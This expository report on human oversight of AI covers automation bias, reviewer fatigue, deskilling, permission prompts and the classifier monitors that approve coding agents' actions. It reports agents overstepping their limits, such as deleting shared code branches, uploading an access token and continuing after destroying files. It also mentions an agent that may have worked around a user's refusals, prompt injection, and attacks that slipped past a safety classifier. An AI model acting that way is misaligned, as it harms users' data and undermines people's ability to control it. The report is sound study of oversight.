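*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing agents, gives a rough idea of how fast attention can fade. Immediately after a visible failure by the agent, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (faults with no outward sign). When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The paper treats these small numbers only as suggestive. Participants were often very confident after missing a defect, so an organisation can't find out whether its reviewers are paying attention simply by asking them.

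The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check the machine. EDPS quotes her calling this "an impossible task", because the operator can't follow the computer's decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. EDPS also cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone.

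Time pressure makes all of this worse. EDPS cites a 2017 paper on aviation and similar fields in which Cummings describes how people neglect evidence against a computer's answer, especially when time is short. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people anchored more on AI suggestions when they had less time to decide.

### People and models together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower) than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

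That average combines opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One set of experiments they discuss found both effects with the same interface:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

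Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI. That would give them a higher c and a lower f.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but newer studies show a similar pattern. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find experiments on generative AI and code their findings, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone. Only 171 results also included the AI's performance alone, and in those the combination scored 0.35 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, and the 171 results may not be typical. But the two sets of studies have almost no overlap, which makes their agreement more convincing.

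An insurer that automates routine claims presumably believes its model handles them at least as well as its staff do. If the insurer is right, these results are a reason not to have people review every routine claim.

### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge also warned that operators lose skills they no longer practise, although they still have to take over when the machine fails. Two colonoscopy studies tested whether doctors who work with AI become worse at doing the procedure without it.

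The first, which Zhou (2025) summarises in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, is an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres began using software that marks possible polyps, but only for some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without the software, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

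The patients in the two periods differed somewhat, and the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

The second study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The seven inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase was not statistically significant and almost vanished once the analysis adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

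The two findings may be compatible. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may be temporary. If that is right, people who switch between working with and without AI are most at risk. That would include the insurer's reviewers if they handled some claims with the model's suggestion and others without.

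### Review in name only

The reviewers in these studies had at least some opportunity to do the job properly. EDPS gives several examples of workplaces where reviewers lack that opportunity. In one example, large technology companies outsource content moderation to subcontractors whose staff have only seconds to judge each item that an automated system flags. At five seconds a case, a moderator would get through 4,320 cases in six hours, while the insurer's reviewers manage 60.

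In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management had set volume targets. In Poland, job centre advisers could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, but the advisers had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

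Nominal review is hard to recognise from the override rate alone, because a very good model and an inattentive reviewer both lead to few overrides. Time per case is more informative, since a reviewer who approves a 12-page claim in four seconds has not read it.

### Two reviewers, one claim

Measuring c and f requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and that usually depends on someone's judgement. People don't always agree with each other, or with their own judgements from a month earlier.

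Suppose two of the insurer's reviewers independently judge the same 200 claims. Each would pay 180 and refuse 20, and they agree on 182, or 91%. Two people who each paid 90% of claims at random would agree on 82% of them on average (0.9 × 0.9 for payments plus 0.1 × 0.1 for refusals). Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), here (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

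The insurer can measure one reviewer's consistency in the same way, by having her review old claims again after she has forgotten them. If that kappa is also low, a second opinion from a colleague won't resolve much, because part of the disagreement comes from each reviewer's own inconsistency.

The Norwegian colonoscopy data illustrate how much skilled people can differ. Before any of them used AI, the six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in between 11.6% and 37.3% of examinations. One doctor's rate rose from 14.3% in the first phase to 27.7% in the last, while another's fell from 36.1% to 28.5%. The doctors saw different patients each time and some of the groups were small, so differences in skill or consistency explain only part of the variation. Pedersen and colleagues also cite studies in which doctors varied significantly in their estimates of polyp size.

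High agreement can also mislead when reviewers all see the same AI suggestion. Two reviewers who accept every output will have a kappa of 1 if the outputs include both payments and refusals. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between people who checked the same AI labels may overstate the quality of the result. The insurer has to hide the suggestion to measure how well reviewers agree on the claims themselves.

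### What helps

One experiment supports warning reviewers about particular cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's general benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a colour-coded (traffic-light) accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so either could explain the improvement. The ratings would also be little help with an error that all three models make.

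Adding a second human reviewer doesn't always reduce errors. Suppose two reviewers each catch 30% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct outputs, and their mistakes are independent. If either can override the model, they catch 51% of errors but wrongly override almost 4% of correct outputs. With a model that is wrong 1% of the time, the error rate after review is 4.4%, which is worse than with one reviewer. If both must agree before overriding, the error rate is 0.95%, which is slightly better than with no review but takes twice as much reviewing as using one reviewer. In practice, their mistakes won't be independent, because both will find the same claims difficult.

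Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the model's answer should prevent anchoring, though it means they have to assess every claim in full. MASAI's radiologists first viewed the images without the AI marks, but the trial did not test that step separately. None of the experiments above tested it either, so the argument for it rests on the reasoning that reviewers can't anchor on an answer they haven't seen.

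Planted errors are wrong outputs that the organisation inserts on purpose and removes before they take effect. They may help measure how many errors a reviewer catches and keep her alert. If three of her 60 daily claims contain planted errors, she sees 60 planted errors in 20 working days, enough to estimate a catch rate of 30% to within about 12 percentage points. The evidence that planted errors keep her alert is mixed. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that a visible failure increases attention only briefly. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers whose first three AI figures were all wrong did no better on the rest than workers whose first three were all correct. Planted errors also won't teach a reviewer a policy exclusion she doesn't understand unless someone explains what she missed.

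An AI's explanations can make people less accurate. EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, and their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. Their 2026 analysis links explanations to larger improvements over people working alone, and finds better results where people and AI handled separate parts of a task, but both findings are exploratory comparisons across studies that also differ in other ways. The insurer could divide the work by having the model check the arithmetic and the reviewer decide whether the policy covers the damage.

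The evidence for limiting reviewers' workloads and protecting those who override the model comes more from experience than from trials. EDPS calls for reviewers to have enough time and the authority to override without fear of consequences, and the Polish and Australian cases show why. EDPS also describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more inclined to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's and tended to put their company's interests first. This suggests formal authority isn't enough if reviewers think their employer wants a particular answer.

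A bonus for accuracy did not help in Beck and colleagues' experiment, though it was only £0.75 and went only to the top 10% of workers.

Making it easier to override a model can also lead to more wrong overrides. Some of the workers had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. As a result, they rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but made fewer wrong overrides, and their overall accuracy was no worse. If a model is rarely wrong, requiring a little effort before each override might even reduce total errors.

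### Who is responsible for the errors that remain

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, concludes that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. He argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. The policies still make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm, because the agency can promise that someone will catch its mistakes. When the algorithm causes harm, the reviewer is easy to blame, and the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility. Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

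EDPS describes how the providers of IBM's Watson for Oncology relied on doctors to notice unsafe treatment recommendations, although many doctors lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge them. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* adds that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, so a reviewer who changes nothing can still lead people to trust the system more than they should.

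In-Mind also partly answers Green by pointing out that catching errors is only one purpose of oversight. A person can explain a decision, listen to an objection and be held accountable. But these benefits require real authority. A patient gains little from being able to argue with a doctor who can't change the AI's decision.

The reply works best for appeals. A policyholder who disputes a refusal brings information that neither the model nor the first reviewer had, and people are more likely to appeal when something has gone wrong. If 20% of disputed refusals are wrong, even a handler who catches only 30% of the errors and wrongly reverses 2% of the correct refusals reduces the error rate to 15.6%. The reply works less well as a defence of having someone approve every output, the kind of review Green criticises. An organisation that relies on such approvals should at least measure how many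 errors its reviewers catch and how many they add, and it should hold the managers who set the workload responsible for the result.

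## Approving and interrupting the actions of agents

After the invented insurer's agent finishes the flooded-kitchen claim, the reviewer receives a two-page summary and can check every line. The summary may be entirely correct even if the agent deleted the policyholder's photographs or sent her bank details to a plumber along the way. Someone can correct a wrong score later because it stays in the file, but an action changes something outside the file, sometimes permanently, and may leave no trace in the finished work.

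Most of the evidence on this problem comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project's code) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning the agent took initiative the user had not intended. Agents can also misjudge what an action will affect, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file, which is called prompt injection.

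*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) draws on 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 207 of which described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Among those, 44% involved overwritten or altered files, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. Of the losses with a known outcome, 40% were at least partly permanent. In 68% of the cases where the report described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a lost scratch file, so these figures don't represent ordinary use.

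### Six ways to grant permission

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent asks before every action and does nothing until the user answers the request, or permission prompt. This is slow. If the insurer's agent takes 50 actions on each claim, a reviewer with 60 claims a day has to answer 3,000 prompts in six hours, or about one every seven seconds.

Allow and deny rules reduce the number of prompts. The reviewer might always let the agent open policy files, never let it delete anything, and have it ask about emails. Zhong and colleagues compared six major coding agents and found that three came with about 120 or more built-in rules for commands, while one had none. Such rules usually match the text of a command, which doesn't reliably indicate its effect, because the same program can be harmless or destructive depending on how the agent uses it. Users also write very broad rules to avoid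 prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and network connections the agent can reach. The agent can work inside it without asking for approval. Two of the six products that Zhong and colleagues compared turn a sandbox on by default, but both offer to rerun a failed command outside it. Choosing the sandbox's limits is difficult. Excluding the insurer's email system keeps the agent from emailing the wrong plumber, but it also blocks necessary emails. If the sandbox includes the claim files, the agent can still damage them.

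With plan approval, the user makes one decision about a whole task. The insurer's agent might propose to read the policy, compare the invoice with local prices and write to two plumbers. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts, which suggests that they give plans more thought. But users may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because they spotted a danger. The agent may also not follow the plan after the user approves it.

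A fifth arrangement gives the decision to a classifier, a second model that reviews the agent's actions. In Anthropic's version, called auto mode, low-risk actions such as reading files go ahead without review. For other actions, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that is deliberately biased towards blocking. It then reasons more carefully about anything it has flagged. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to allow an action. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

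Finally, the user can turn off approval prompts, which some developers call "YOLO mode". Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started this way. The user is then on the loop only if she is present to watch the agent and stop it.

### Approving without looking

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar approval prompts. Anthropic reported in its engineering post that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and in its August 2026 announcement it gave a figure of 97%. Like a low override rate, these figures don't prove inattention, because most of the actions were probably harmless.

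Users' own accounts are more direct evidence. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. But about 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Fatigue may therefore do less harm than the overall approval rate suggests, provided the prompt makes the risk visible.

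Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem more likely to scrutinise its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents produced, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, and the difference was not statistically significant. Respondents scrutinised actions that used the internet or outside tools the least, with 36% often approving them without close review. For reading passwords and other sensitive files, the figure was 21%.

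Developers who knew about the risks were no more cautious. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to review actions less closely, and they showed no sign of compensating with other safeguards.

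Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither sample is representative. Approving an action without close review can also be sensible if the action is familiar and harmless, so Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit rather than a mistake.

Even an attentive user can't make a good decision if the approval prompt doesn't show what will happen. Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some had both problems). For example, an agent may ask to run a setup script without showing what the script does, so a user who approves the request authorises whatever the script contains.

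Better information might solve this second problem, but more attention won't. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without close review. The survey can't show whether inspecting the changes made developers more careful or whether careful developers inspect changes anyway.

### People against a classifier

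In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscription plans. An update dated 22 October extends the change to most Claude apps. To justify the change, the company published a comparison with 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor recruited the testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The command never ran, whatever the tester decided. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

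| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the drop may have occurred because people who approve quickly were more common among those who had seen 50 prompts.

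There are several reasons to be cautious about the comparison. Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in agents that work for longer without interruption. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful than usual. On the other hand, they worked in a test environment, where a destructive command could not damage anything of their own. A developer protecting her company's live database might do much better than 13.6%.

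The classifier may also do worse on real cases than on commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. In Anthropic's engineering post, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which agents had gone beyond what users wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic calls replacing careful manual approval with the classifier "arguably a regression" and advises against doing so on high-stakes infrastructure. Two outside firms stress-tested auto mode for Anthropic. One firm's attacks all failed, but the other found attacks that the classifier missed, and it still missed some after Anthropic had strengthened it.

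A fair comparison also needs to count wrong refusals, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. The August study doesn't report this figure for people or for the classifier. In the engineering post, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. Suppose the invented insurer's agents take 50,000 actions a day, of which five are dangerous. At the rates in these tests, people would let through about four of the five each day. The classifier would let through about one every two days, but would wrongly block about 200 harmless actions a day. Most of those blocks would cause little disruption, because the agent usually finds another way to continue.

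Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously damaging action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because a model graded the harm and users had chosen their own settings, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

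The software developer Simon Willison accepts that a classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that this one still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents.

These weaknesses can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%, at least for prompts that people answer dozens of times a day. The gap is much weaker evidence about a person who has to approve two or three consequential actions and has time to read them.

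### When users write the rules

People who tire of prompts and distrust classifiers could decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

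Participants in one group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

The people who wrote rules had the least protection. They blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, while those who answered every prompt blocked 60%, an adjusted difference of 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but Yan found no reliable time saving once the time spent writing the rules was included.

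The main reason is that people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them as prompts, and they then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The group that answered every prompt approved 40%. Part of this difference arises because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, which left the more permissive participants to answer. But that can't explain why the group that wrote rules blocked less overall. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already done their checking.

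In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who still approved 46% of them. Any system that escalates risky actions to its user could have the same problem.

The simulation put nobody's real money or messages at risk, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended. Participants may also have welcomed some of the unrequested actions. Among people who answered every prompt, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which doesn't look like a failure of oversight. Because a "never" rule blocked every action it covered, the study is better evidence that people hesitate to make firm rules than that rules can't protect them.

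### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users tend to manually approve fewer actions and interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a February study of how people used its products, found that new Claude Code users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work in response to one message.

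These users may have moved from checking each step to watching the work as a whole. Some of the increase could also come from the settings, because users who have turned off approval prompts can't stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. We can't tell from either explanation whether the interruptions came in time to prevent harm. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it.

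On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. These pauses help when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but they don't prevent mistakes it makes with confidence.

The February study also classified individual tool calls, the steps in which an agent uses an outside program or service. By its estimate, 73% had some human involvement and 0.8% appeared irreversible. A model made these classifications, which are hard to verify because the record of an agent's work may not show whether the person involved read anything or whether a deleted file had a backup. Even at 0.8%, an agent that makes 50 tool calls per claim would take one irreversible action for every two or three claims.

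People seem to interrupt mainly to correct the agent's direction. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, 51% because it had changed more than they asked, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Such commands may simply be rarer, but either way, a high rate of interruption is poor evidence that users would notice a dangerous action.

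Interrupting an agent also requires someone to watch it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, while 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose both answers, and how closely they watched depended on the task. One interviewee described giving up on review when a deadline was three hours away.

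Even a refusal can be ambiguous. Another interviewee turned down several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject either one action or the whole approach. If the insurer's reviewer refuses to let the agent open a policyholder's medical file, she probably doesn't want it to get the same information from an old email.

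### Can people still step in when it matters?

Anthropic's February study concludes that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that effective oversight depends on whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene when it matters. The results for permission prompts support the conclusion about approvals, but the conclusion about intervention assumes that people who rarely intervene will still be able to.

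Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi dispute that assumption in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that using an agent weakens the abilities needed to oversee it. A user has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each step is safe, remembering what the agent has done and anticipating what it will do next. The agent produces plans, explanations and tool calls faster than she can read them, so she falls back on shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will follow its plan or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. They see this as a new case of the skill loss Bainbridge described.

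They also criticise Anthropic's own guidance, which they say emphasises instructions at the start and requests from the agent later on. Both let the agent decide what the user sees. Mitchell and colleagues want deliberate pauses at important points and interfaces that help users regain an understanding of the situation. They also want employers to rotate overseers and give them practice in doing the work unaided. They warn that companies may train later models on the behaviour of inattentive users, which would make the problem worse. Salerno and colleagues raise a related concern about systems that learn a user's preferences, since someone who has clicked "allow" 50 times may have been tired or in a hurry.

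*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of its evidence on declining skills comes from chatbots and older forms of automation. It doesn't establish how quickly people who supervise agents lose the ability to intervene, or whether the proposed remedies would prevent that loss. Adding pauses could make things worse if users treat them as more prompts to click through.

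Still, Anthropic's standard is hard to meet without the kind of support Mitchell and colleagues describe. A person can't intervene in an action she doesn't know about, and only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited what their agents did. An agent's own report can't replace a log if the agent destroys a file and carries on as though nothing had happened. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, 59% of the responses called for clearer limits, a better view of what the agent was doing or ways to undo its actions.

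This is a reason for the invented insurer to block deletions outright, hold emails to tradespeople until the reviewer has seen the recipient and the text, and let the agent read the claim file without asking. With one or two such emails per claim, the reviewer has time to read them. The insurer can check whether she does by planting errors, in this case harmful emails. If she approves most of those, her power to intervene is mostly nominal.

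## Finding and handling edge cases

A reviewer can correct a claim only if the workflow sends it to her. The invented insurer's Danish invoice had a confidence score of 0.96 and reached her only because of the €5,000 limit. An organisation therefore needs ways to notice edge cases without relying on the model's confidence, and a plan for handling them.

### Six causes

The right remedy for an edge case depends on its cause. The invented insurer might meet any of these:

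| Cause | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rare but valid input | An invoice in Danish kroner | Extend the document reader to other currencies |
| Corrupted input | An upload that broke off, leaving half of each photograph grey | Ask for the file again |
| Input unlike the training data | A fire in a home battery, when hardly any customer had one in the training years | Send such claims to reviewers until there are enough to train on |
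| Ambiguous case | A pipe that dripped for weeks and then burst, under a policy that covers only sudden damage | Have senior handlers agree on a criterion |
| Gap in the rules | A neighbour's drone breaks a skylight, and the policy doesn't mention drones | Have a manager decide and write it down |
| Shock | A river floods 3,000 homes in one night | Bring in extra staff and a common procedure |

Misidentifying the cause of an edge case wastes effort. If experienced handlers disagree about dripping pipes, another 1,000 such claims won't improve the model, because the labels will contain the same disagreement. A shock differs from the other causes because each claim may be ordinary on its own. The model was trained on plenty of flooded kitchens, but a fraud check that flags several similar claims from one street would flag every house on it.

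### Five checks and what they miss

The checks that take the least effort run before the model does. A schema lists the fields an insurance claim must have and the type of each, and a range check limits their values. These checks catch a missing policy number, a date in the future or an amount of minus €400. They would accept €17,200 for a kitchen repair even if the figure were wrong, because some kitchen repairs cost that much.

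Next, the insurer can measure how unfamiliar an input is. To compute a distance score, it represents each claim as a list of numbers, usually taken from inside the model, and measures how far a new claim lies from its nearest neighbours in the training data. An energy score uses the raw scores that the model computes before it turns them into probabilities. Suppose one claim has raw scores of 9, 5 and 2 for flood, burst pipe and leaking roof, and another has 3, −1 and −4. The probabilities depend only on the differences between raw scores, so both claims get a 98% probability of flood. Energy, which in its simplest form is −ln Σ exp(raw score), also depends on the size of the raw scores. It is −9.02 for the first claim and −3.02 for the second. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy, so the second claim is more likely to be unfamiliar.

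An analyst has to choose a cutoff for such scores. If she flags the strangest 1% of claims, reviewers get 100 more a day, most of them harmless. The kroner invoice might still not be flagged, because it has the same layout as any other invoice, and a model whose training never required telling currencies apart may have no internal feature that does so.

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct answers. Analysts look for it in whole batches of claims. To calculate the population stability index (PSI), a common measure in credit scoring, they divide a variable into bands and add up (a − e) × ln(a/e) across the bands, where e is a band's share of the training data and a is its share of the current data.

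| Claim amount | Training data (e) | This week (a) | (a − e) × ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €1,000 | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| €1,000 to €5,000 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Over €5,000 | 10% | 30% | 0.220 |
| PSI | | | 0.322 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. This week's claims need a closer look, though the PSI alone doesn't show whether a flood or a broken document reader caused the change.

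PSI barely reacts to changes in small groups. If kroner invoices rise from 10 a day to 50, a PSI for currency is only about 0.006. PSI also misses changes in the correct answers. If a court rules that policies must cover slow leaks, the amounts, dates and photographs look the same, so PSI stays near zero while the model starts getting these claims wrong. The insurer would notice sooner by comparing the model's answers with reviewers' recent decisions.

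A hard rule sends every claim in a specified situation to a person, whatever its score. The insurer already has one for injuries and could add one for foreign currencies. Such a rule works only if somebody has thought of the situation and the software recognises it. The currency rule would not catch a foreign-currency claim if the document reader had already entered the currency as "EUR".

Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought of, but they arrive after the damage and come mostly from people who lost out. A policyholder who receives €540 for a €4,000 repair will call, but one who is overpaid by the same amount probably won't.

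An input that looks normal and gets a confident wrong answer can pass all five checks. The invoice for 4,000 kroner passes because the amount is plausible, the photographs are familiar, the batch looks stable, no rule applies and the customer is happy. Only the weekly audit could still catch the error. If the insurer pays ten such claims a day, the auditor will draw one about every four or five weeks, and she still has to notice the currency. Running a second, independently built document reader and reviewing the cases where the two disagree would probably find these errors faster, unless both readers make the same mistake.

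### Why testing doesn't reach the tail

The tail is the large collection of situations that each occur very rarely. Engineers can't rule out failures in these situations by testing until nothing fails, because a passed test is weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose a new version of the insurer's workflow handles 3,000 test claims without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the claims are independent, the chance of n claims without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on p. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n. For 3,000 claims that is 0.1%, so the workflow could still fail on an average of ten claims in a day of 10,000.

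The insurer would need 30,000 claims without a failure to lower the bound to one failure a day, and about 11 million, or three years' worth, to lower it to one a year. But it retrains its model every quarter, and strictly speaking the count restarts with each new version.

It is also optimistic to assume that test cases are independent, since three thousand claims from the same storm are closer to one test repeated many times. Random samples consist mostly of common cases. If one claim in 10,000 involves a home battery, 30,000 random claims will contain about three. Engineers can collect battery claims on purpose, but only after somebody has thought of batteries, so some edge cases will first appear in live operation.

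### What to do with a flagged case

A workflow that flags an insurance claim can abstain, or give no answer. This prevents a wrong payment but leaves the policyholder without a decision, so the claim has to go through another step.

The workflow can also take a safe default, an action chosen in advance because it does little harm if the case turns out badly. The insurer might pay €500 for emergency drying and hold the rest. Whether a default is safe depends on the circumstances. Holding a payment is much more tolerable when the claim is for a broken fence than when a family has no heating in January.

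Asking for information is often the easiest way to handle an edge case. The policyholder could state on the claim form whether the amount is in euros, and a reviewer would not need to see the claim. This works less well when the policyholder doesn't know the currency or would gain from misstating it.

Escalating a claim to a human reviewer costs more and helps only if the reviewer has knowledge the system lacks. The reviewer also needs to know why the claim was escalated. A note such as "The currency may not match the supplier's address" is more useful than a low score because it shows the reviewer where to look.

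### How a robotaxi asks for help

Robotaxis, which are taxis without a human driver, combine these responses in traffic. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a large fleet in the United States. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes what happens when one of its cars meets an ambiguous situation:

1. The car sends a question to a remote assistant. At a construction site, for example, it may ask which lane a row of cones is meant to close.
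2. The assistant sees live video from the car and a 3D picture of what its sensors have detected, and can rewind the video.
3. The assistant answers the question, tells the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, proposes a path.
4. The car checks the advice against its own sensor data and decides whether to follow it. If it finds no safe way to continue, it stops, and Waymo may have to send someone to collect it.

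Waymo's assistants aren't on the loop, because they don't watch the cars between requests and can't step in uninvited. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (February 2026), answers take seconds on average, and the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an answer arrives. An assistant is in the loop only when a car waits for the answer. If a car misreads a situation with high confidence, it doesn't send a request.

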